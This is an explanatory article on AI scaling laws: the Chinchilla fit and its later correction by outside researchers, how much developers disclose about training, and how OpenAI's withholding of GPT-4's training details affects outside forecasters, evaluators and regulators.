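# Secrecy about AI scaling results and its effects on outside forecasting and oversight

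## What scaling results are and who outside the labs relies on them

Scaling results are measurements of how an AI model's performance changes when its developer makes the model larger, trains it on more data or uses more computing power to train it. Developers usually summarise them in a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts a model's error or performance from its size, training data and training compute (the total number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, in the training run). A company can use the formula to estimate how well a very expensive model will perform before paying to train it. Between 2020 and 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Meta published many scaling results. Most developers of the most capable models have since stopped publishing them, so forecasters, independent testers and regulators lack figures that the companies themselves use.

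### How a language model learns, and what its loss measures

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes data through many layers of simple connected units. The strengths of the connections are the model's parameters. A large model has billions of them, and training sets their values. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program compares those probabilities with the actual next token, then adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over billions or trillions of tokens.

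The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For a single token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is 0 if that probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 2.30 if it was one tenth. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) averages the loss over passages of 1,024 tokens and reports it in nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

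Developers call this first, large phase of learning from text "pretraining". It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training, using chosen examples or reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises others. Bengio and colleagues found that improvements since January 2025 had come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The scaling laws of 2020 to 2022 describe pretraining loss, so even a complete set of them would now cover only part of what makes a model capable.

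### The formula

The standard form comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, the DeepMind paper that introduced a model called Chinchilla. They trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted the final losses with

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because text is partly unpredictable and no amount of computing changes that. A/N^α is the penalty for finite size: even a perfectly trained model with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^β is the penalty for stopping after a finite number of steps on a finite sample of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly the two penalties shrink as N and D grow, and A and B set their overall strength. All five constants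 come from fitting the formula to real training runs.

Kaplan and colleagues supplied the link to compute. Running one token through the model takes about 2N operations, since each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about 4N more. Over D tokens that gives

C ≈ 6ND

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. DeepMind gave it the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, for which Hoffmann and colleagues state 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP. The rule of thumb's estimate is within about 2 per cent of that figure.

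Mixture-of-experts models use only part of their parameters for each token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes one with 16 billion parameters in total and 2.8 billion active per token. An outsider who knew only the total would overstate the model's compute nearly sixfold.

For a fixed C, many combinations of N and D are possible, and a compute-optimal fit picks the one with the lowest predicted loss. *Chinchilla Scaling*, a commentary by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, points out that the full formula predicts the loss for any choice of N and D. The formula therefore still applies when companies train smaller models for longer than is compute-optimal, which they often do because small models are cheaper to serve.

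*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) re-estimated the constants in DeepMind's Chinchilla scaling law from DeepMind's published chart as E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658. With these constants, the predicted loss for Chinchilla is about 1.97. If compute increases tenfold, split evenly between parameters and tokens, the predicted loss falls to about 1.92, and the part above the floor E shrinks by a third. Yet the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token rises only from 13.9 to 14.6 per cent, and nobody can tell from that whether the larger model will write working software.

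A forecast of abilities therefore needs a second fit, from loss or compute to test scores. In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) modeled accuracy directly from compute. Their formula is −log Q = A/C^α, where Q is accuracy on a benchmark (adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests), C is compute, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. They fitted it on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP and predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times more compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about two percentage points. The work came from Apple, which released the losses and scores, so some scaling research is still public. But Apple's largest runs used less than a tenth of the compute used for Chinchilla, a model from 2022. Only the developers of today's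 largest models can check whether the same curves hold for them.

### Fits, data mixtures and training logs

Developers hold three kinds of information about scaling, and none of them can stand in for the others.

A fit shows how much the loss or a score improves for each increase in size, data or compute, and where the improvement should flatten out. It is an average over a whole body of text and doesn't show which skills account for the improvement. It also depends on the conditions that produced it. Kaplan and colleagues tied their numerical values to one training set and warned that some of their constants depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning.

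The data mixture, meaning the proportions of web text, code, books, synthetic text and other sources in the training data, is the best guide to which skills a model is likely to have. Apple's team trained one set of models on 75 per cent web text, 15 per cent code and 10 per cent mathematics, and another, with the same setup, only on a web-text collection called C4. The C4 models improved smoothly on eight general benchmarks as training compute increased, but on code and mathematics they stayed at chance level at every scale up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP. Anyone who saw only the general benchmark results would have had no warning of this.

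The mixture also changes the fit. In *Scaling Laws for Optimal Data Mixtures*, Shukor, Bethune and colleagues (2025) rewrote the standard formula so that its constants depend on the proportion of each data source. In the simpler version, the mixture changes only the floor, E. In the fuller version, it also changes A and B, and therefore how much a developer gains from adding data or parameters, as the survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains. Using constants fitted on models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, Shukor and colleagues predicted the web-text loss of models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on new mixtures, with a mean error of about 0.3 per cent. A published fit is therefore hard to apply to anyone else's model unless its mixture is also published, and the mixture alone doesn't give a rate of improvement.

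A training log records what happened during a run. The fullest early example from a large company is the logbook for Meta's OPT-175B, a 175-billion-parameter model. Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) released it with the code in *OPT*. Over two months on 992 chips, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and, by the team's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The loss shot upwards several times, and the engineers went back to an earlier saved copy, lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and carried on. They also tried a different training algorithm mid-run and abandoned it. A smooth curve shows none of this. Every return to an earlier copy repeats work that 6ND leaves out, so the run uses more computation than the formula suggests. The log also helps a reader judge whether a disappointing model reflects a limit of scaling or a run that went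 badly.

Developers differ in how much of this they publish, even for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. *What Carries Forward?* (Ul Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documents behind 41 open releases against 24 disclosure criteria. Only two releases met the criterion for final training compute, and only three met the one for data composition. Meta's first Llama report named its data sources and the share of each, but the later Llama reports in the study give no such breakdown. The criteria are strict, and some developers who failed them had still given partial figures. Other developers publish nearly everything. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), for example, offers every training dataset for download.

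### Who uses this outside the companies

Forecasters want to know how much the next tenfold increase in compute will improve AI models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* pages provide a database of over 3,700 models, along with estimates of training compute, data supplies and hardware limits. Making a forecast from such records requires knowing both the compute and the abilities of the same models. For open-weight models, outsiders can usually estimate training compute as 6ND, or six times the parameter count times the number of training tokens. The parameter count is public, and most developers state the number of tokens (Ul Islam and Zaman gave 37 of the 41 releases credit for data size).

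Compute estimates are scarcer for closed models, which outsiders can reach only through the developer's service. In a selected sample of 62 systems, Costa's *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found estimates for all 35 open-weight models but only 8 of the 27 closed ones. Researchers can still fit curves to closed models, as *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) does for a graduate-level science test, but only where the compute is known. The gaps are unlikely to be random, since disclosure depends on the company and the year. A curve fitted to the remaining models may therefore be misleading about the models that matter most.

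Evaluators, the outside teams that test models for dangerous abilities, try to judge what a model may be able to do that their tests missed. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who can only send prompts and read answers cannot cover the vast range of possible inputs, and that their results depend heavily on how skilfully the prompts draw an ability out. Knowing the share of dual-use material in the training data (material with both harmless and harmful applications) would help evaluators anticipate what the model has learned and aim their tests accordingly. But evaluators rarely if ever receive training data or even basic training documentation, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026).

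Charnock and colleagues built their case from existing literature, company reports and expert discussions, so the benefit of disclosing data proportions has so far been mostly argued rather than demonstrated. Apple's C4 experiment lends it some support, but only at small scale and for harmless skills. The drawbacks of disclosure are clearer. Rivals could copy a company's methods of selecting data, and attackers could exploit details of its safety training. Publishing a scaling fit also gives competitors the result of hundreds of training runs they did not pay for.

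Regulators have to decide which models to examine and when. Some laws use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer takes on legal duties. One advantage of this measure is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, whereas test scores are available only afterwards. An early signal is useful because companies sometimes use models internally that outsiders have never seen. Bengio and colleagues identify these as the systems policymakers know least about.

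Compute is a rough guide to danger, however. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can pass on advanced abilities with a small fraction of the compute used to train the stronger model. A regulator with only a compute figure would miss that. The developer's scaling fits and data mixture would give the regulator a better idea of which models deserve a closer look, though it would still need to know about post-training.

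### From publication to withholding

- January 2020: Kaplan and colleagues publish OpenAI's fits.
- March 2022: Hoffmann and colleagues publish DeepMind's Chinchilla fits.
- May 2022: Zhang and colleagues publish Meta's OPT-175B logbook.
- March 2023: OpenAI releases its GPT-4 report without the model's size, data or training compute.
- August 2026: Costa finds no public compute estimate for any closed 2026 release in the sample.

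## Chinchilla: what outsiders could do with a published fit

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper shows how much outsiders can do with a large developer's scaling law once it is public. Hoffmann and colleagues published their formula, fitted constants, model shapes and charts of their results, but did not release the underlying data. Within about two years, researchers without access to DeepMind's records had used that material to explain why OpenAI's earlier scaling law led to different recommendations, and to find and correct an error in DeepMind's fit.

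### Two laws, two kinds of model

Both laws are compute-optimal fits, but they divide compute differently between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^0.27, where C is compute. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put both exponents at about 0.5. If compute grows a thousandfold, OpenAI's law makes the model about 155 times larger and the dataset about 6.5 times larger, while DeepMind's law makes both about 32 times larger.

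Developers had followed the earlier advice. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, yet each company trained its model on about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann's team predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times the data, would do better for the same compute. They built that model, Chinchilla, and it scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, against Gopher's 60.0 per cent. In a smaller test at 10^21 FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters, close to the size DeepMind's law recommended, also beat one of 4.74 billion, close to OpenAI's recommendation.

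So publication had first spread an expensive mistake through the industry, and then spread the correction.

### Explaining the gap from published details

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's learning-rate schedule had skewed its scaling law. Developers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and OpenAI had used one long schedule for all its models. A short run on a long schedule ends before the rate has come down, so its loss is higher than it would be on a schedule that matched the run's length. DeepMind showed that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, but did not show that this changes the law.

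Two groups tested other explanations in 2024. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, worked mainly with arithmetic. OpenAI had left embedding parameters, which turn tokens into the numbers a model works with, out of its counts. In a large model they are a negligible share of the total. In a model with about 10 million other parameters they make up half, and OpenAI's models ranged from 768 to 1.5 billion non-embedding parameters. From DeepMind's table of model shapes, Pearce and Song derived a rule for converting between the two counts:

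N_total = N + 47,491 × N^(1/3)

where N leaves out embeddings. They substituted this into DeepMind's formula and generated artificial loss curves for 20 models covering OpenAI's size range. The exponent for model size over that range came to 0.74 with DeepMind's own constants, almost the same as OpenAI's 0.73. They also trained five models of under 5 million parameters and got 0.49 when they counted everything and 0.74 when they left out embeddings. OpenAI had not listed the shapes of its models, so the calculation assumes that they resembled DeepMind's.

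Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, trained new models instead. They did more than 900 runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, starting from a close copy of OpenAI's setup and correcting it step by step. On the web-text dataset RefinedWeb, the exponent for model size fell as follows.

| Training setup | Exponent for model size |
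|---|---|
| Close copy of OpenAI's setup | 0.835 |
| Count the compute used by the final layer | 0.706 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 |
| Match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.571 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size, with no decay | 0.497 |

Leaving out the final layer, which produces the token probabilities, understated compute by about 10 per cent for the larger models and 90 per cent for the smallest. The warm-up, during which the learning rate rises, lasted 1.57 billion tokens for every model, so small models reached their most efficient point before it had finished. OpenAI's fixed batch of about half a million tokens also left small models with only a few hundred weight updates each. These faults distort the small runs most, which changes the slope of the fitted line. The decay schedule, which DeepMind had suspected, moved the exponent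 by only 0.03.

The two groups disagree about how much the counting explains. Pearce and Song call it the primary cause. Porian and colleagues reply that it explains OpenAI's final figure of 0.73, which already included a correction for batch size. They say it cannot explain the uncorrected figure of 0.88 because it leaves out the warm-up problem. Both groups depended on details that the formula alone would not have given them, such as OpenAI's warm-up length and DeepMind's table of model shapes.

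### Three estimates from one set of runs

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated their law in three ways.

For the training-curve method, the Chinchilla researchers trained each size of model on four schedules, the longest 16 times as long as the shortest, and recorded the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they picked the run with the lowest loss and noted the model's size. They fitted a power law to those sizes and found that the best model size grew as compute to the power of 0.50.

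For the equal-compute method, the Chinchilla team fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10^18 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP. At each budget they trained models of many sizes, giving the smaller ones more tokens. The final loss fell and then rose as model size increased, because the smallest models lacked capacity and the largest had seen too little text. The team fitted a parabola to the losses at each budget and took its lowest point as the best model size. A power law fitted to the nine best sizes showed the best size growing as compute to the power 0.49.

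The formula method used all the final losses at once. The team searched for the values of E, A, α, B and β that brought the formula's predictions closest to those losses. They measured the misfit with the Huber loss, which penalises large misses less than squaring them would, so a few odd runs do not dominate the fit. The exponent for model size is then β/(α + β), which came to 0.46.

DeepMind described the three results as comparable, and the exponents are close. The recommendations still drift apart as models grow:

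| Model size | Training-curve method | Equal-compute method | Formula method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion parameters | 1.5 trillion tokens | 1.7 trillion tokens | 4.1 trillion tokens |
| 1 trillion parameters | 21.2 trillion tokens | 26.5 trillion tokens | 94.1 trillion tokens |

For Gopher's compute budget, the formula method gave an optimal size of 40 billion parameters, but DeepMind built a model with 70 billion. The team attributed the discrepancy to a slight curvature in the data at high compute. Outsiders later found that a programming choice had caused it.

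### Recovering the data from a chart

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) records that DeepMind never released the raw results of its equal-compute runs. But its Chinchilla paper contained a scatter plot with one dot per run. A dot's horizontal position showed the training compute, its vertical position the model's size, and its colour the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues, at Epoch AI, converted the chart to a format that lists every dot's coordinates and colour, then used the axis labels and colour scale to turn these into values for compute, size and loss. The scale had only 256 colours, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of more than 400 runs and set aside five in which large models had been trained on extremely little text. Including those five did not change their main conclusions.

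They then repeated the formula method with DeepMind's misfit measure and starting points. Their constants differed from the published ones and fitted 90 per cent of the runs better.

DeepMind's stated uncertainty also looked too small. DeepMind put the exponent for model size between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu's team used 240 runs and calculated a range about 50 times wider. The width of such a range shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so matching DeepMind's precision would take 50², or 2,500, times as many runs, which is about 600,000. DeepMind probably ran fewer than 500.

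After the first version of the replication appeared, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the lead authors at DeepMind, confirmed the cause. The team's program had averaged the misfit over all the runs instead of adding it up. This made the quantity it was minimising hundreds of times smaller, so the optimizer, the routine that searches for the best constants, stopped before finding them. The same error produced the narrow range. The team had measured uncertainty by refitting the formula to many random samples of the runs, but the optimizer barely moved from its starting point each time, so the answers were almost identical.

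Rounding added a further error. The paper printed β as 0.28, while a comment in its source file gave 0.2849. For a typical dataset of 100 billion tokens, this rounding alone inflates the data term of the formula by about 13 per cent. Rounding explains most of the poor fit to the recovered runs, but the early stop matters more for deciding how large a model to build, which is what developers care about.

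### The optimum at Chinchilla's budget

A worked example shows the size of both errors. Replacing D with C/6N in the loss formula leaves N as the only unknown. The loss is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

At that point, making the model 1 per cent larger and adding 1 per cent more data would reduce the loss equally. Solving for N gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)), with G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

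and D is then C/6N. Take C as 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP, so that C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the corrected constants, αA is 167.6, βB is 762.9 and α + β is 0.7136. That makes G about 0.12 and the exponent 0.513, and N comes to 72 billion. The same steps with each set of constants give:

| Constants | α | β | Best model size | Best number of tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as printed | 0.34 | 0.28 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
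| DeepMind's, before rounding | 0.3392 | 0.2849 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Corrected by Besiroglu's team | 0.3478 | 0.3658 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |
| The actual Chinchilla model | – | – | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

The unrounded constants reproduce the 40 billion parameters in DeepMind's paper. The corrected constants give almost exactly the size of the model DeepMind built, and they make the formula method's result consistent with those of the training-curve and equal-compute methods.

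A developer who trusted the printed constants would have wasted roughly a fifth of its compute. Those constants would have led it to train a 32-billion-parameter model on 3.0 trillion tokens. By the corrected law, that model's loss is only about 0.007 above the best possible for the same compute, but a run with a better balance between model size and training data could reach the same loss with about 80 per cent of the compute. The developer's model would, however, have been smaller and so cost less to run.

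Besiroglu and colleagues found that, for runs of 10^26 FLOP or more, the corrected fit is consistent with a range of 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. At 10^26 FLOP, that means a model of between about 650 billion and 2 trillion parameters. Narrowing the range takes experiments larger than DeepMind's, which few people outside the big companies can afford.

### How sturdy the result is, and how rarely anyone can check

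In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) used a standard formula to calculate the sizes of DeepMind's 50 models from their published shapes, and every result differed from the published size. The difference averaged 7.4 per cent and reached 15.2 per cent. A variant of the formula that counts extra parameters in each layer matched the published sizes of 44 models. They refitted the scaling law with all three sets of sizes, and the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

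They then distorted the model sizes on purpose. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the ratio but left it steady as compute grew. Adding the same number to every size made the ratio drift with compute, an error roughly like the one OpenAI introduced by leaving out embeddings. DeepMind's rule therefore holds despite fairly large mistakes in counting parameters. Since the study reanalysed DeepMind's own runs, it provides little evidence about whether the rule holds for other data or training methods.

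Few scaling papers would allow this much checking. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 of them and reports analysis code for only 19 of 42. Of the full 51, 23 did not describe how they fitted their curves, 15 did not explain how they counted parameters or compute, and only 17 supplied their measured scores or saved models. DeepMind's mistakes were in these same areas. If its paper had contained only the formula and the constants, other developers could still have used them, but nobody outside DeepMind could have discovered that they were wrong.

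### Developers that still publish

Some developers have continued to publish fits. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists Meta, DeepSeek, Microsoft and Amazon among the users of DeepMind's equal-compute method. The list also shows a drawback of publishing for the developer, since DeepMind's competitors got a tested procedure without having to develop it themselves.

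Meta published an equal-compute chart for its Llama 3 models in 2024. Czech's team extracted the points, much as Besiroglu's had done, and reproduced Meta's exponent for data, 0.537. They then fitted the full formula to the same points and found that, by comparison, Meta's parabolas had overestimated the best number of tokens by about 60 per cent. A parabola is symmetrical, but the real valley is usually steeper on one side, and the fit gets worse when the trial models are mostly on one side of the lowest point. Most of the error in the Llama 3 fit disappeared once the team removed budgets with badly centred trials or very flat valleys.

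The misjudgement wasted about 6.5 per cent of the training compute for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. That is more than four times the compute used to train Chinchilla. The wasted compute was worth about $1.4 million (90 per cent range of $0.4 million to $2.9 million), a small loss for Meta. The curves from DeepMind and DeepSeek show similar signs of off-centre trials.

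DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, also published fits in 2024 and suggested that the best split depends on the quality of the data. On a public collection called OpenWebText2, it found an exponent for model size of 0.578, higher than on its main dataset, which it attributed to the better text. Porian and colleagues trained on the same collection and got 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs used up the collection's roughly 30 billion tokens and started repeating them, but they left the question open. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the gap between those exponents changes the recommended tokens per parameter by a factor of about 2.3.

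A few developers release the whole record of a model's training. *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, came with every intermediate checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training), the exact data mixtures and a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned source text for pretraining. An outsider can measure any skill at any saved stage of training and see when it appeared, which no published curve allows. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release that includes checkpoints from post-training. *Puro-2B* (2026) lists other examples, including OLMoE, which has public training logs, and SmolLM3, which has a public data mixture.

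Most of these models are small, and their developers often deliberately ignore the Chinchilla ratio. SmolLM3 has 3 billion parameters and trained on about 11 trillion tokens, or about 3,700 per parameter. By the 6ND rule, it used about a third of Chinchilla's compute. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss only for a fixed training budget, which doesn't include the cost of running the model afterwards. Czech and colleagues say the largest models in frontier families are still often close to compute-optimal, so compute-optimal fits are most relevant to them.

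### Can open results stand in for closed ones?

If open developers publish this much, outsiders may lose little from the silence of closed ones. There is decent evidence for this. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's combined capabilities index is eight points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap has widened slightly since October 2025.

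*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) provides the other support. It relates the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to their training compute, release period and developer. Among the top models, compute accounted for 80 to 90 per cent of performance. If private techniques matter so little, a curve fitted to open models should also work for closed models whose training compute is known, though outsiders often do not know it.

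That percentage covers a period in which the compute behind the best model rose about 5,000-fold, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, and growth that large outweighs every other factor. The difference in compute between this year's open model and this year's closed one is much smaller, so differences in efficiency matter more to a forecaster comparing the two. Mertens and colleagues estimate that some developers get up to 61 times more out of their compute than small developers do. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets about 41 times more out of its compute than one at the 10th.

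The study is also weakest on the closed companies. For 16 large models, the team had to take parameter and token counts from LifeArchitect.ai, a website that publishes estimates. Compute still dominated when they repeated the analysis without these models, but that check leaves out large closed models whose behaviour is in question. The regression's central estimate is that OpenAI is about ten times more efficient than small developers, but one standard error either side spans about 1.4 times to nearly 80 times. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are about as imprecise. These results therefore don't show whether the closed companies train more efficiently than the open ones, which readers would need to know to justify using open results as a substitute. The sample also leaves out reasoning models, where reinforcement learning adds a separate scaling question.

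Some parts of a fit carry over from one training recipe to another better than others. The exponent for how the best model size grows with compute carries over fairly well among ordinary text models. Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.50 on the C4 web-text collection and 0.53 on computer code, and Porian's team got about 0.5 with a more modern design. The exponent carries over less well to models that handle other kinds of data. Czech and colleagues cite a model trained on mixed audio and text for which β is 1.56 times α, and a mixture-of-experts model trained on several kinds of media for which the ratio is 1.91. These ratios imply exponents of about 0.61 and 0.66. Anyone who applied the text law to such models would give them too much data and too few parameters as compute grew.

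The remaining constants, which determine how good a model is for a given amount of compute, transfer least well. They change with the data mixture, and the 41-fold spread within single companies suggests that they also change with many other factors.

The four-month lag doesn't settle the matter either. An open model can catch up with a closed one by a different route, such as distillation, so similar scores don't show that the two followed the same curve. The open-weight models near the frontier may also not be the ones with published records, since Ul Islam and Zaman found that few open releases disclose even their final training compute.

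Open results are therefore a reasonable guide to the general shape of scaling and to how a developer might divide its budget, but a poor guide to what a particular closed model can do. This limitation matters less to someone forecasting the next decade, who can accept a four-month delay, than to an evaluator deciding how thoroughly to test a closed model before its release, when no comparable open model exists yet.

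## GPT-4: what was withheld, why, and what leaked

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, three years after publishing its first scaling law and one year after DeepMind corrected it with the Chinchilla paper. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that it omits the model's architecture, including its size, and the hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method.

The report still describes the model in general terms. GPT-4 is a Transformer, the standard neural-network design for language models. OpenAI trained it to predict the next token in public and licensed data, then refined it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The report gives a few details about the data only because they affected test scores. OpenAI included part of the training set from GSM-8K, a school mathematics benchmark, in the pretraining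 data. It also included parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, by accident, so it left that benchmark out of its results.

OpenAI was more open about performance. GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent on MMLU, compared with 67.6 per cent for Chinchilla. The report also shows that OpenAI had predicted some of GPT-4's results from far smaller models.

### Predictions that outsiders could not check

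The first prediction concerned the final loss. OpenAI fitted

L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is training compute, c is the floor, and a and b are fitted constants, with b negative. The models used for the fit had at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results, and it proved very accurate.

The second concerned HumanEval, a public test of writing short Python functions. Here OpenAI used models with at most one thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

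−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is an average over problems and α and k are positive constants. Apple's researchers later used a formula of the same shape for benchmark accuracy. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups, according to how well the smaller models did on them. The report plots the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. It says that the other five came out almost as well, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems.

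OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remain hard to predict. On a task called Hindsight Neglect, for example, earlier models had done worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Still, the results suggest that OpenAI could forecast some useful abilities across a thousandfold increase in compute, which is what outside forecasters most want to do.

Outsiders could not do the same with the published plots. The horizontal axis shows compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, not in FLOP. If C₄ is GPT-4's compute and x is that fraction, the formula becomes

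L = (aC₄^b)x^b + c

A reader who measured the positions of the dots, as Besiroglu's team did with the Chinchilla chart, could estimate b and c. That would be enough to predict the loss of a model trained in the same way with ten times GPT-4's compute. The reader still would not know how much compute GPT-4 used, or where another company's model belonged on the curve.

OpenAI also measured the loss on its internal code, which outsiders do not have, so they cannot compare that loss with their own models' losses. The formula's only input is C, so it does not show how OpenAI divided its compute between parameters and tokens. HumanEval is public, but the plot depends on smaller models that the report does not identify. OpenAI says it registered its HumanEval predictions before training finished, but names no outside body that held them.

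One attempt to estimate the size of GPT-4's training dataset shows how little could be inferred from the loss plot. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) used the plot, OpenAI's 2020 scaling law and a guess at the model's size to estimate about 28 trillion training tokens. That was 20 times the largest dataset any developer had reported, and about twice the figure that leaked a few months later.

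### The commercial case

OpenAI said it withheld the details because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, said competition mattered more. Kahn (2023), in a *Fortune* article on the launch of GPT-4, quotes him as saying that "it is simply a competitive environment". He said OpenAI did not want rivals to replicate its work quickly, and that safety would become a reason later, as models grew more capable.

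The commercial argument has some force, since rivals can use a published scaling fit without paying for the training runs behind it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that a company that cannot keep the profits from its ideas has less reason to pay for new ones. A rule that forced every developer to publish might therefore slow research down.

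Bostrom also lists incentives that would remain under such a rule. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start. The inventor may own something that the idea makes more valuable, and researchers prefer employers who let them publish. In *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, Patel and Wong (2023) wrote that OpenAI's most durable advantages were its users, its engineers and its ability to stay ahead with new models. They argued that OpenAI kept the design secret because others could replicate it, and expected Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others to match GPT-4 soon anyway. If they were right, publication would have reduced a head start that was already short.

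Google made a more specific argument when Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) asked major developers about 100 items of information, including training compute, for *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*. Google replied that FLOP and parameter figures, combined with a description of the architecture and a summary of the data, could give competitors an idea of its approach. It said the same information could also help "bad actors triangulate even more specifics", and that reverse engineering might then expose security weaknesses.

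The arithmetic supports Google on disclosing compute and active parameters together, but much less on disclosing compute alone. By the 6ND rule, a training run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP could mean 300 billion active parameters and 11 trillion tokens, or 1 trillion active parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens. If the developer also discloses the number of active parameters, anyone can work out the number of tokens. Rivals can still use the compute figure alone to estimate how efficiently the developer trains, by comparing it with the model's test scores.

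Google's security argument is harder to assess because the company does not explain in its statement how an attacker could use a FLOP count to find a weakness. Wan and colleagues point out that Google and Anthropic both disclosed how they protect their model weights from theft, where secrecy would seem easier to justify. They think disclosure at that level of detail reduces security little, if at all. IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses, published their training compute, though neither has as much to lose as Google. Anthropic gave a standard answer for 27 of the 100 items, citing only competitive advantage and intellectual property.

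These commercial reasons are weak arguments against confidential disclosure to a regulator or auditor, who does not sell a competing model. They do call for strict limits on who sees the figures and where those people work next. OpenAI accepted the principle of confidential disclosure in 2023, when it promised in its GPT-4 report to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. But OpenAI would choose these parties, and they would have no supervisory role.

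### Safety, careless rivals and hostile states

Sutskever was blunter about OpenAI's earlier openness in a March 2023 interview with The Verge, quoted by the blogger Tim Boucher: "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if it was going to become extremely potent. In Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), recorded at about the same time, he gave the example of a model that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, handling the paperwork, the hiring and the experiments. He also said that models were not yet capable enough for safety to be the reason for keeping them closed.

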